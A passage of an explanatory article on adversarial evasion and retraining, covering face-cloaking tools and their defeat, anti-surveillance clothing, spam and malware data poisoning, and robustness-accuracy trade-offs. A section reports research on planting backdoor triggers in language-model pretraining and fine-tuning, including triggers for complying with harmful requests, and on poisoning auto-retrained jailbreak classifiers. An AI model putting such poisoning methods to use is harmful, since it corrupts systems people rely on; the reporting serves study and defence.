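They also trained a small network to spot altered photos, using 25 celebrities for training and 20 others for testing. Of the photos it flagged, 99.8% were altered, and it flagged 99.8% of the altered photos. A company with such a detector could throw away the altered photos, and the police could use it to find people who had tried to hide. But the detector did not always work on photos altered with a different tool. A version trained on Fawkes photos was 99.4% accurate on LowKey photos, while a version trained on LowKey photos caught only 43.9%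 of Fawkes photos.

Waiting for newer recognition models also worked, though more slowly. The original Fawkes, from July 2020, seriously disrupted only the extractor it had been built against. Version 1.0, from April 2021, made the extractor it targeted misidentify its users every time and fooled several others in common use, but it failed against MagFace, a method published a month before its release. LowKey fooled MagFace but did poorly against a version of CLIP, a general image model from OpenAI, that the researchers had adapted to faces. The adapted CLIP still misidentified 16% of LowKey users' photos, about twice its ordinary rate.

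To look at a longer period, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues went back to ordinary image classification. They built adversarial examples against four image classifiers that were among the best available in 2015, then showed the same images to later ones:

| Classifier | Published | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy on the 2015 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | December 2015 | 76% | 8% |
| Dual Path Network | July 2017 | 80% | 25% |
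| WSL-ResNeXt | May 2018 | 85% | 49% |
| ResNeSt-101 | April 2020 | 79% | 38% |
| ViT-16 | October 2020 | 83% | 57% |

They describe the attack as nearly ineffective against later models, which is an overstatement, since even the 2020 model lost 26 percentage points. The attack's decline is still clear enough, though none of these models had trained on it. A cloak that fails most of the time gives little protection to someone hiding from a face search.

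### One ordinary photo

In all of these tests, the evader had altered every photo. When Radiya-Dixit and colleagues added a single unaltered one, the protection broke down. In the example with Alice, suppose a friend posts an ordinary picture of her with the vector (0.9, 1.2). The street camera's photo is only 0.4 away from it, so the system returns Alice's name, however many cloaked photos she has posted.

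This seems to contradict Shan's statement that Fawkes works when cloaked photos outnumber uncloaked ones. The difference probably comes from how the matcher chooses a name. The Fawkes team had tested systems that train a classifier to sort photos into a fixed list of people. Such a classifier is trained on all of a person's photos, so the proportion of cloaked ones matters. A system that looks for the nearest vector needs only one uncloaked photo. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that this design is closer to how large face search systems work, since nobody has a fixed list of everyone on the web. They also tested classifiers, and the simplest kind was easier to fool, with error rates of at least 93%, but it too recovered after training on altered photos.

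### Keeping the accurate model

A robust extractor may be slightly less accurate on ordinary photos, as the CLIP version was, and a company might not accept that for the sake of the few people who use Fawkes. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues addressed this by using two models. The system first runs MagFace, the more accurate one, and accepts its match if the nearest stored vector is close enough. Otherwise it runs the robust model. They set the distance limit so that fewer than 2% of ordinary photos went through both.

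This works because cloaks push a person's stored vectors away from everybody's. When a camera photographs the person's bare face, MagFace finds no close match, and the system falls back on the robust model. The pair was at least as accurate as MagFace alone on ordinary photos (96.6%) and still resisted the cloaks. If a police officer will check the results, the system can show the top candidate from each model. Showing both found the right person more often than showing MagFace's top two candidates, because the models make different mistakes.

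Evaders could respond by cooperating. If Alice cloaked her photos to resemble Bob's ordinary face, a camera photo of Bob would produce a confident match with Alice. The company could then check whether the matching photo of Alice was altered, and use the robust model if it was. The evaders would have to get past that check too, and they would again have to alter their photos before the company chose its method.

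The experiments differ from real use in ways that could favor either side. They used neatly cropped photos of celebrities, only one evader at a time, and extractors from research rather than a company's actual system. A real service also has to work out whose face is in each scraped photo, but these photos were already labeled. On the other hand, the experiments counted only the top match, while the police might look through 50 candidates. The results also depended on the cloaking tools being public. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues accept that a tool with secret randomness for each user might prevent a company from training on its own cloaked copies. They call designing such a tool an open problem, and point out that the company could still wait for better models.

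### The assumption behind Zhao's reply

In his reply to Clearview, Zhao said that training on cloaked photos would corrupt its model "because his model will not know which photos are cloaked". His argument depends on that assumption. A company that only adds cloaked photos to its collection gets a matcher that fails on the people who used the tool, as the 55% to 77% errors show. But a company that can run the tool doesn't need to know which of its scraped photos are cloaked. It can cloak photos of celebrities, keep the originals, and train on the pairs. It can also build the detector and remove the cloaked photos. Fawkes was free and open-source, so anyone could do this.

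Zhao also expected a person's cloaked photos to outnumber the older ones over time. That doesn't help against a nearest-vector system, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggest the even simpler workaround of matching new photos against only the pictures posted before the first cloaking tools came out. Ton-That's claim that it was too late is therefore strong for anyone who already had identifiable photos online in 2020, but weaker for someone whose first photos appeared later, such as a young child.

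The evidence supports only half of his suggestion that cloaked photos could improve Clearview's model. An extractor can learn to recognize people in cloaked photos. But its retraining also included ordinary photos of the 265 celebrities, so the experiment can't show whether the cloaked copies helped with anything besides cloaks. Pairing two models improved the results because the models made different mistakes.

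### Microsoft's service and the Fawkes update

In early 2021 the Fawkes team noticed that some cloaked photos had stopped working against Microsoft's Azure face service. Wenger told Heaven that the change was sudden and that the team didn't know the cause. Heaven suggested that Microsoft might have changed its algorithm, or that the service might have seen so many cloaked photos that it learned to recognise them. BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026) says the team reported evidence that Azure had undergone adversarial training against Fawkes. Wenger was more cautious, and a better model would have had the same effect without such training.

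The team responded with version 1.0. According to Softpedia's *What's new in Fawkes 1.0* (2023), it switched to a newer type of extractor as its surrogate and chose at random among several models for each cloak. Fawkes worked against Azure again, and Wenger called the episode "another cat-and-mouse arms race".

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues concluded a few months later that no arms race of this kind could exist. The two accounts are about different photos. Wenger's team could improve the tool to protect photos that nobody had published yet, but the new version could do nothing for photos already cloaked with the old one, which by then had about half a million downloads. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested this by cloaking half of a celebrity's photos with each version. The new version alone had caused errors 100% of the time against the same extractor, but the mixture caused errors 6% of the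 time.

So the tool's makers and the companies were in a race, but the tool's early users couldn't take part in it. Even a new user would have needed version 1.0 to work against every later matcher, and it had already failed against MagFace. Its random choice of models didn't help either, because training on the tool's output defeated version 1.0 along with the others.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues worried most about people who posted photos online only because they trusted the tool. That worry remains. BGR's January 2026 article still described Fawkes as a way to hide from face recognition, though it noted that the app was last updated in May 2022 and that its effect on modern AI tools was unclear.

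### Newer ways to protect a face

Much of the later research on cloaking has made protection easier or stronger without changing which side moves last. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) describes FaceCloak, a system from Georgia Tech that needs only one photo of a person. It generates eight artificial pictures of the same face with different expressions and lighting, then searches for one pattern that disguises all of them. The user can add that pattern to any later photo almost instantly.

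Unlike the tests of Fawkes, the test of FaceCloak used clean stored photos and cloaked the photo to be identified. This is the situation when a stranger finds a cloaked picture of you online and wants your name. The right person was not the top match in 81% to 88% of searches, averaged over six matchers, and was not among the top five in 75% to 83%.

Those are good figures for a single photo, but people post many. If each of ten cloaked photos independently had a 15% chance of identifying its owner, there would be an 80% chance that at least one did. The real figure is probably lower, because photos of one person are not independent. Yahn and colleagues found that the cloaks also survived blurring, noise and compression reasonably well. They did not test FaceCloak against a company that trained on its output or tried to remove the pattern, although their code is public.

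Removing the pattern is known as purification. The recogniser runs each photo through software that restores a clean-looking picture, then computes a vector. Zhang, Yang and colleagues tried this on Chameleon, an earlier tool that gives each user a personal mask, in *Asymmetric Invertible Threat* (2026). Most of their restoration methods substantially weakened Chameleon's protection. A method trained to reverse the masks weakened it most, but general-purpose image restoration also worked.

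Zhang, Yang and colleagues then built a tool that depends on a secret key for each user. They trained it against a restorer that was also learning, much as GPT-Red trained against defenders that were learning. The tool kept faces from being matched 96% of the time on average, across ten people and eight matchers, and it resisted the restoration methods they tried. The key is close to the secret randomness that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had in mind. The tool could still fail against later restorers, since it has been tested only against those of 2026, and its developers say they offer no general guarantee.

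Another group of tools tries to make photos useless for training rather than misleading. Researchers led by Daniel Ma at Deakin University in Australia developed one called unlearnable examples, which makes tiny changes to a photo that cause a model to ignore it. They claimed that companies couldn't train against this because the model would never learn from the photo. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of protection tools, reports that later researchers weakened early versions with steps as simple as turning the photos grey.

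### Artists' pictures and image generators

Image generators have created a related problem. With a handful of pictures, anyone can fine-tune a public image model to depict a particular person in invented scenes or to imitate a particular artist, a process known as personalisation. Protection tools alter the pictures before publication so that a model fine-tuned on them reproduces the person or style badly.

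Most of these tools run a separate search for each picture. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (Park, Kang and Ahn, 2026) compares eight such tools, which took from four seconds to almost 28 minutes per picture. The paper's own tool searches only once, during training, and then needs about one second per picture. The paper scores generated faces by multiplying the share of pictures that contained a detectable face by how closely the faces resembled the real person. The score was 0.44 without protection, 0.15 with the best earlier tool and 0.06 with the new one. One older tool made the imitation of faces slightly better than it was without protection. On artists' work, a measure of how closely the generated pictures matched the artist's style fell from 0.38 to 0.16.

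Park and colleagues included purification in the training, rewarding the tool only when its protection survived a random treatment such as compression, resizing or added noise. The protector can thus use a form of the retraining loop too, but only before publication. Their main comparison used one older image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, both to build the protection and to test it.

The protection on a picture often fails without anyone attacking it. Sun, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?*, compressed protected portraits as ordinary JPEGs and halved their size, roughly what happens as pictures pass between phones and websites. They then gave the portraits to software that edits faces or makes them talk, and measured how similar the results were to those from unprotected portraits. A similarity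 of 1 would mean that the protection had no effect.

| Protection tool | What it should prevent | Similarity before compression and resizing | Similarity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF-RAP | Editing | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| FaceLock | Editing | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Anti-Forgery | Editing | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| FaceShield | Editing | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Silencer-I | Talking video | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| AdvDM(-) | Talking video | 0.54 | 0.71 |
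| Mist | Talking video | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| PhotoGuard | Talking video | 0.54 | 0.65 |

DF-RAP lost the most. Its designers had built it to survive the compression that social networks apply, but not compression followed by resizing. FaceLock kept most of its effect. By this measure, Anti-Forgery and FaceShield had little effect to begin with. The tests covered only 100 faces, and other measures of picture quality changed less consistently, but similarity to the unprotected result rose for all eight tools.

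Cloaks alter details that people don't notice, and compression saves space by discarding those same details. Sun and colleagues used this to build a purifier that shrinks the picture to break up the cloak's pattern, then sharpens the face and background again with ready-made software. It needs no training and much less computing than purifiers based on image generators.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that researchers have tested most protective tools only against opponents who adapt little or not at all. Their survey lists 15 tools meant to keep image generators from learning a picture or a style. They class 11 as not adapted to countermeasures, including Glaze, a well-known tool for artists, two as designed to withstand ordinary processing, and two as designed to withstand purification, which removes faint noise. Visible changes such as digital make-up hold up better against purification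 because they don't rely on such noise. But a company can still switch to a different recogniser or learn what the make-up looks like.

### Disguises worn at the camera

By contrast, a person who wears a disguise in front of a camera acts after the company has installed its software, so the evader can study the software and choose a disguise that beats it. If the company updates the software, the evader can choose a new one. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues agree that this kind of evasion favours the evader, and their argument against Fawkes doesn't apply to it.

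Researchers showed in 2016 that a printed pair of glasses could fool a face matcher whose inner workings they knew. Later work covered patterned T-shirts and make-up designed to work from several camera angles. By 2026 such clothing was on sale to the public. Vargas (2026), in *Anti-surveillance clothing is getting cheaper, but don’t expect an invisibility cloak*, judged that the patterns confuse only some systems and that the clothing works better as a statement about privacy than as reliable protection.

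Many of the patterns target a different part of the system than Fawkes does. Before a matcher can compare faces, software has to find a person or a face in the picture. A pattern that makes the software miss the person also prevents the match, but it doesn't change the face, so the matcher can still identify it if a different detector finds it. The Week's *Adversarial clothing could be the new trend* (2026) quotes a related warning from Vargas's article that a test against one object detector can't prove that a garment defeats face recognition in public.

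The most ambitious recent project is noRecognition, by Bill Swearingen, a security specialist in Kansas City. According to the Israeli news site Srugim (2026), Swearingen ran more than 31 million tests over a year, using reinforcement learning to find patterns that confuse detection software. The project beat all 11 open-source detectors it tried, but finding a separate pattern for each is much easier than finding one that beats them all. Swearingen told Fast Company Middle East that beating a single model was a solved problem, and that the search was now for one pattern that works across many.

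The project had its first public test in August 2026, at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas. Swearingen covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with a pattern and sent it past a camera from Flock, a company whose cameras read number plates across the United States. "We proved it was effective," Swearingen said, according to TechSpot. The test involved one car and one type of camera, and the reports don't include how often the camera failed. It also provides little evidence about face recognition.

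Even a pattern that usually works may not be enough on video. If it fooled the software in 90% of frames, and the frames were independent, the software would miss the wearer in ten frames out of ten only about 35% of the time. The true chance is probably higher because neighbouring frames look alike, but a person walking through a city passes many cameras, and each one gives the software another chance to recognise them.

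Infrared-blocking glasses show how narrow a disguise's effect can be. *Anti-Surveillance Tech Is Coming as the Demand for Anti-AI Detection Increases* (2026) describes a test by the news site 404 Media of lenses that blacken the eyes in infrared pictures. An iPhone, which uses infrared light to check its owner's face, would not unlock for someone wearing them. An ordinary daylight photo of the same person still worked for a face search.

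The evader's advantage also depends on finding out what works. A spammer with a test account could see which messages arrived, but someone walking past a police camera sees no result and may learn of a failure only when it is too late. Swearingen therefore has to test patterns on open-source detectors and hope they work on other systems, which is also how Fawkes chose its cloaks.

Swearingen withholds the strongest patterns so that camera companies can't train on them. Srugim adds that updating millions of installed cameras would be difficult and expensive, which would give the evader more time. But a pattern is hard to keep secret if it is sold on clothing. Fast Company reported that a fundraising campaign, partly to pay for fabric, had brought in more than $40,000. Once people wear a pattern in public, cameras record it, and anybody can buy the garment. A bold pattern that few people wear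 may also draw attention, much as "V1agra" made spam easier to catch.

The pattern stops the software from recognising the wearer, but the camera still records. If the company keeps the video, it can run better software on it a year later, when the wearer can no longer change what they wore. A worn disguise then has the same weakness as a cloaked photo. The recogniser therefore has the last move when the video is archived, while the evader has it when a system, such as a gate or a live alert, checks people as they pass and then deletes the pictures.

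## When attackers corrupt the retraining

A company that trains on the attacks it collects lets attackers write part of its training data. Anyone can email a spam trap, upload a file to VirusTotal or post text on a web page that a crawler will copy. To corrupt the system, an attacker has to get samples into the collection, have them given labels that will be accepted for training, and supply enough of them to change its behaviour. Several of these attacks work even when the labels are correct.

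### Junk mail full of ordinary words

In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, showed how to ruin SpamBayes, one of the two filters that Wittel and Wu had attacked with padding. They imagined an organisation that regularly retrains the filter on everyone's mail. The attacker could write anything in the body of a message but had little control over its headers, and every attack message was correctly labelled as spam for training.

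The simplest attack message contained an English dictionary of 98,568 words. Training on padded spam made a filter treat a few office words as signs of spam, and training on this message extends that to almost every English word, so the filter begins to block legitimate mail. Users who keep losing messages will switch the filter off or search the junk folder by hand, and either way they see the spam.

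A few messages can do so much damage because most words are rare. Suppose a Bayesian filter has trained on 5,000 honest messages and 5,000 spam messages, and the word "quarterly" appears in 50 of the honest ones and 5 of the spam ones. The word is ten times as common in honest mail, so it is good evidence that a message is honest. The attacker then sends 101 messages containing it. Now it appears in 106 of 5,101 spam messages, or about 2.1%, which is about twice the 1% rate in honest mail, so it has become evidence of spam. For a message with five such words, the odds go from 100,000 to 1 that it is honest to about 39 to 1 that it is spam. The attack has less effect on a common word. If "Thursday" appears in 10% of honest mail and 3% of spam, the same attack raises the spam figure only to 4.9%.

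SpamBayes combines its word scores with a different formula, but the effect is similar. Nelson and colleagues' practical attacks worked best with the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, a network of online discussion groups, because that list included slang and common misspellings. When attack messages made up 1% of the training mail (101 messages added to 10,000), the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail.

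The 1% figure makes the attack look subtler than it was, because each message was enormous. When the Usenet version made up 2% of messages, it contained 6.4 times as many words as all the other mail combined, so an operator who checked message sizes would have noticed. Nelson and colleagues thought an attacker could adjust the messages to avoid such checks, but they didn't test this.

They also tried a narrower attack, in which a company bidding for a contract wants to keep a rival's bid from being seen. The company sends junk containing words the bid will probably use, such as the rival's name and products. With 300 attack messages alongside 5,000 ordinary ones, guessing 30% of the words in a message was enough to change the filter's classification of 12 of 20 target messages.

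The team then tested two defences. The first measured the effect of each new message before the filter learned from it, by training small filters with and without the message and counting how many legitimate messages each classified correctly. Dictionary messages reduced that count by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4, so a cutoff between the two caught every dictionary message without rejecting any of the 120 ordinary spam messages in the test. This defence requires several extra training runs for every message, and it failed against the narrow attack because that attack targets a bid that hasn't arrived yet.

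The other defence moved the filter's thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of spam and legitimate mail alike, so a higher threshold might still separate them. The filter then never classed legitimate mail as spam, but it put almost all the spam in its "unsure" category, even when attack mail was only 1% of the total, which left users to sort it themselves.

### False reports and doctored files

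Labels are easier to corrupt when users supply them, and large mail providers let users report both missed spam and legitimate mail wrongly marked as spam. The best-documented case in *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), a survey by a Google researcher, is Gmail. Between late November 2017 and early 2018, spammers made at least four large attempts to shift Gmail's filter by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". Bursztein gives no figures for how far they succeeded.

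Antivirus companies have had similar trouble with shared verdicts. Kaspersky Lab (2015), a Russian antivirus company, said that an unknown source uploaded bad files to VirusTotal in 2012, causing false alarms at several companies, including Kaspersky. The vendors met privately in October 2013 to plan a response, without knowing who was responsible. In 2015 Reuters cited anonymous former employees who accused Kaspersky Lab of faking malware to harm rivals. Its chief executive denied this. Krebs on Security (2015) interviewed the head of Dr.Web, a competitor, and reported that both Dr.Web and Kaspersky Lab had run experiments to expose vendors who blindly accepted other firms' findings.

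Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Under Siege*, tested how this could affect detectors that learn from such verdicts. They added a small, inactive piece of known malware to harmless Android apps. All 160 apps that they uploaded to VirusTotal raised alarms, from an average of 13 of 62 antivirus products. In simulations, mislabelled apps making up 1% of the training set cut the share of malware that a neural network caught from 55% to 43%, with one false alarm allowed per thousand harmless apps. The most robust classifier lost about one percentage point. In a targeted attack, five altered copies of TikTok labelled as malware, or 0.015% of the training data, were enough to make three classifiers flag the real TikTok when allowed a false alarm rate of 1%.

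Here too, an attacker can do damage even when the training labels are correct. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) gave harmless programs an unusual combination of properties to serve as a marker. Antivirus products correctly label these programs harmless, so a classifier trained on them learns to treat the marker as a sign of safe software. The attacker then puts the same marker on malware. Researchers call this kind of planted weakness a backdoor.

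When 6,000 marked files made up 1% of its training set of Windows programs, the detector caught fewer than 3% of the marked malware samples it would otherwise have recognised. Its accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1% on average, so a routine accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. This was the most favourable case for the attacker, who could set any of 2,351 properties. When Severi and colleagues let the attacker set only the 17 properties their tool could change in a working program, the detector still caught 56% of malware carrying a conspicuous marker and 83% of malware whose marker resembled ordinary software.

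The less conspicuous marker was much harder to clean out of the training data. Severi and colleagues tried three ways of filtering the files before training:

| Filtering method | Conspicuous marker: planted files removed (of 6,000) | Clean files lost | Inconspicuous marker: planted files removed (of 6,000) | Clean files lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering similar files | 3,372 | 93,430 | 1,607 | 115,282 |
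| Scoring statistical outliers | 961 | 44,999 | 328 | 45,000 |
| Anomaly detector | 6,000 | 11,480 | 204 | 8,927 |

Clustering threw away about a third of the 300,000 clean harmless files in the training set and still missed many planted ones. The anomaly detector removed all the files planted in the conspicuous attack while discarding about 4% of the clean ones, and the malware detector recovered almost completely. But the anomaly detector worked only when the researchers restricted it to the 32 most influential properties. On the full list, it found about 1% of the planted files.

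### Planting documents on the web

Language models learn mostly from public web text, in a long first stage called pretraining. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of that text to poison a model. Larger models would then be harder to poison, because they train on more text.

In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a test of that assumption, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish into the training data, then checked whether the phrase made the finished model produce gibberish.

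The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, although the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If success had depended on the share of poisoned text, an attacker would have needed roughly 5,400 documents for the largest model.

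Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the extra clean text. Another likely reason, as in the spam example, is that a trigger phrase that appears nowhere else is like a very rare word, so more clean text does little to contradict what the model has learned about it. General damage, however, depends on the corrupted share of the training data. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text as this share, $\varepsilon$, grew. They found that the harm was roughly $C\varepsilon^a$, where $C$ and $a$ depend on the model and the stage of training. If $a$ were 2, cutting the corrupted share to a tenth would cut the harm to a hundredth. A huge collection of clean text therefore protects a model fairly well against a general loss of quality, but apparently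 not against a hidden trigger.

The 250 figure comes from teaching models to produce gibberish, which is easy to teach and fairly harmless, and nobody knows whether the number holds for models much larger than 13 billion parameters. The researchers did find a similar pattern for a more dangerous behaviour, complying with harmful requests, when they planted examples in fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. But they didn't test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the safety training that companies apply later. In a separate experiment, a trigger that made a model switch from English to German slowly lost its effect as the model trained on more clean text.

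The attacker also has to get the documents into the collection, which Anthropic considers the main obstacle. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance of doing this through comment sections by simulating each stage on stored web pages. Comments appeared on 3.4% of pages. Software that extracts the text kept 72% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that remove low-quality pages. The combined success rate is about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. Graf and colleagues think automated commenting could do this.

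Their other results are more reassuring. Using a model to rewrite web text before training, as some developers do, removed gibberish attacks, though about two thirds of planted false claims survived. In a test with claims favouring one brand over another, fine-tuning on clean data left about 40% of the bias in the smallest model and under 15% in one with 709 million parameters.

Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker chooses the samples before the developer inspects the data and the model. Photo cloaking fails for the same reason, and Carlini says in *A Last-Minute Keynote Talk for DLS* that poisoning can plant backdoors but can't protect people from face recognition. But a planted document, unlike a cloaked photo, only has to get past the checks on one training run, and the people checking don't know which phrase to look for.

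### What the precautions cost

Designers can limit how much a recogniser learns from any one source. Bursztein recommends capping the examples that each user contributes, or giving each further report from the same user less weight. This would weaken a campaign of false "not spam" reports, though spammers can buy more accounts. But a new trick often reaches the recogniser through only a few people, so the cap also slows learning when speed matters most. Stricter labels have the same drawback. One of the Android collections described earlier required 15 antivirus products to flag an app. That rule would have kept out most of the apps that Lan and colleagues doctored, but it would also keep out new malware that few products recognise yet.

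Another precaution is to test each retrained system on trusted examples before releasing it. Bursztein calls these examples a "golden dataset" and says they should include both known attacks and normal content. The test would catch a dictionary attack, which damages all kinds of mail, but it would miss a lost bid or a backdoor unless the examples happened to include the right message or marker. Somebody also has to keep the examples up to date, or they will gradually stop resembling the mail people receive.

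Companies can also run the new version alongside the old one on the same traffic and compare their decisions before letting the new one act. A sudden change in how the new version treats one sender or subject may point to poisoning, but real new attacks also cause sudden changes, so a person has to investigate. If a bad update gets through, the company can restore the old version, but the system then loses everything it has learned since, including how to stop the latest tricks. Restoring the old version doesn't help if the poisoning began before the company saved it. Graf and colleagues warn that a language model poisoned in pretraining may have to be trained again from scratch.

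Delay is useful because labels improve with time, as they did for the 6,315 files that at first fooled every antivirus product, but it also gives new tricks longer to work. If a filter retrains once a week, a trick that appears on a random day works for about three and a half days on average before the next update. If the operator holds each batch back for two weeks of checking, that rises to seventeen and a half days. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found that an attacker who corrupted 1% of the training data could badly distort a classifier that retrains automatically on newly discovered jailbreaks. They argued that such a system can't combine fast adaptation, good generalisation and resistance to manipulated data.

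A company can reduce the delay by adding a signature that blocks the exact file within minutes, and training its classifier on that file only after the checks. A mistaken signature does less damage than a mistaken training example because it affects only files that contain the same bytes, though those can include legitimate files, as the false alarms of 2012 showed.

### When collecting attacks helps

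Retraining on collected attacks is safest when they contain something that legitimate inputs lack, such as the spelling "V1agra". Dictionary spam has no such feature. Before retraining, an operator can check how often the suspicious features occur in mail or software it already trusts. This check needs plenty of trusted data and is weakest for rare features, which are also the easiest for an attacker to corrupt.

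Retraining is riskier when outsiders can submit unlimited samples, when attackers can manipulate the reports or scanners that supply the labels, and when updates go live before anyone has tested them. Public malware feeds have the first two problems, and they contain so many files that checking them carefully takes a lot of work.

A company can avoid most of these risks by writing its own attacks, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red, because outsiders then contribute few of the training examples. But the system learns only the tricks that the company's attacker can find, and samples from outsiders are often the first sign of the tricks it misses.

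## Whether perturbation lowers or raises accuracy over time

Retraining can make a recognition system worse at its ordinary work even when nobody has corrupted the training data. Learning the spelling "V1agra" costs a spam filter nothing, but learning to distrust the word "Thursday" costs it some honest mail. Whether the operator comes out ahead depends on the clean accuracy $C$, the robust accuracy $R$ and the share $q$ of inputs that evaders have perturbed. Accuracy on the real mixture of inputs is

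$$A=(1-q)\,C+q\,R$$

Suppose retraining lowers accuracy on clean inputs from 97% to 96.5% and raises accuracy on perturbed inputs from 30% to 95%. If a fraction $q$ of inputs is perturbed, retraining raises overall accuracy when $65q > 0.5(1-q)$. This holds when $q$ exceeds $0.5/65.5$, which is about 0.76%, or one input in 131.

| Share of inputs perturbed | Overall accuracy before retraining | Overall accuracy after retraining |
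|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97.0% | 96.5% |
| 0.76% | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| 5% | 93.7% | 96.4% |
| 20% | 83.6% | 96.2% |

Operators rarely know $q$ because they can count only the attacks they catch. To estimate it, they have to label a random sample of inputs by hand. At the break-even point, a sample of 1,000 would contain about eight perturbed inputs, but could easily contain four or twelve by chance.

Evaders also respond to the retraining, and their response changes $q$ and $R$. If they give up, overall accuracy settles at 96.5%, which is higher than it was under attack but half a point lower than if nobody had ever attacked the system. This loss lasts as long as the operator keeps the defence. If the evaders switch to a new trick that works as well as the old one and still perturb 5% of inputs, overall accuracy is 93.2%, slightly lower than before the retraining. So perturbation lowers accuracy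 in the long run if making the system robust lowers its clean accuracy and the operator can't make up the loss in some other way.

### Throwing away useful evidence

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves for a simple model that making a system robust can unavoidably reduce its accuracy. The system sorts inputs into two classes, labelled 1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature, which matches the right label 95% of the time, and many weak features, each only slightly correlated with the label.

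Suppose there are 900 weak features, and each averages 0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. The sign of a single feature would identify the class correctly 54% of the time. Averaging all 900 shrinks the noise to a thirtieth of its size, so the sign of the average is correct 99.9% of the time. A system trained only for accuracy on clean inputs will therefore rely mostly on the weak features.

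If an evader can move every feature by up to 0.2, the weak features' average goes from 0.1 to −0.1, and the system that relied on them is right 0.1% of the time. The strong feature is always 1 or −1, so a shift of 0.2 can't change its sign. A system that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate whether or not anybody attacks it. Its accuracy on clean inputs is 4.9 points lower, but by the formula above it is the better choice if evaders perturb more than about 5% of inputs.

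A cleverer mix of the features doesn't get around this. A system with 99% clean accuracy can make mistakes on only 1% of inputs. The strong feature is wrong on 5%, so in at least four fifths of those cases the system must side with the weak features against the strong one. After the attack, the weak features of every input point to the wrong class, while the strong feature is still right for 95% of inputs. Those inputs look exactly like the cases in which the system had learned to overrule the strong feature, so it overrules it again at least four times in five. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability $p$ and the system's clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, then

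$$R\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p$ at 0.95, a system with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy. More training data doesn't raise this limit, because it comes from the two classes themselves.

The office words that spammers used as padding behaved like weak features, because each gave little evidence of whether a message was spam, and a spammer could add all of them at once.

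Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same mechanism in real images by training linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. The ordinary classifier gave some weight even to pixels only weakly related to the answer, while the adversarially trained one gave them none. An ordinary classifier limited to the more informative pixels was robust without adversarial training. As the researchers added pixels, its accuracy rose on clean images and fell on adversarially perturbed ones.

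They also trained neural networks on three image collections. With few training images, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, most clearly for handwritten digits. The benefit shrank with more images, and on the full collections adversarial training lowered clean accuracy, especially when the training attacks were stronger.

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, cite earlier work in which adversarial training lowered clean-image accuracy by about 10 points on CIFAR-10 and about 15 points on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photos. If a developer lost 15 points of accuracy on clean images and gained 40 points on perturbed ones, overall accuracy would rise only if evaders perturbed more than 27% of inputs.

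Malware detectors seem to have lost much less accuracy. In the three-year Android test by McFadden and colleagues, adding attacked apps to the monthly retraining lowered the average F1 score by only 0.01. An operator can also avoid some of the loss by keeping both kinds of model, such as MagFace and a cloak-resistant face matcher.

### Whether the cost is inevitable

Critics have questioned whether the simple model describes real recognition problems. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* objects that the model's evader does not produce proper adversarial examples, because the altered input looks more typical of the other class. An average of −0.1 across the 900 weak features is about 65 million times as likely in the wrong class as in the right one, while the strong feature favours the right class by only 19 to 1. Even someone who knew what both classes normally look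 like would therefore choose the wrong label.

Whether this objection applies to real systems depends on what people see. When Alice cloaks a photo, her friends still recognise her, so it would be strange to say that the photo now shows somebody else. The simple model fits this case if the strong feature stands for what people notice and the weak features for patterns that only software uses. Tsipras and colleagues lean towards this reading. They suggest that software may outscore people on some image tests because it uses brittle patterns that people ignore. If so, some of the accuracy lost to robust training came from patterns that people don't use.

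*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) makes a different argument, based on the distance between classes. Suppose an evader can change each pixel by at most 8 out of 255, and every photo of a cat differs from every photo of a dog by more than 16 in at least one pixel. Then no altered cat photo can be identical to an altered dog photo, and a classifier that gave each altered photo the label of the original would be perfectly accurate and robust. The paper found that the classes in standard image collections are well separated in this sense, and concluded that the trade-off in image classification is "not intrinsic".

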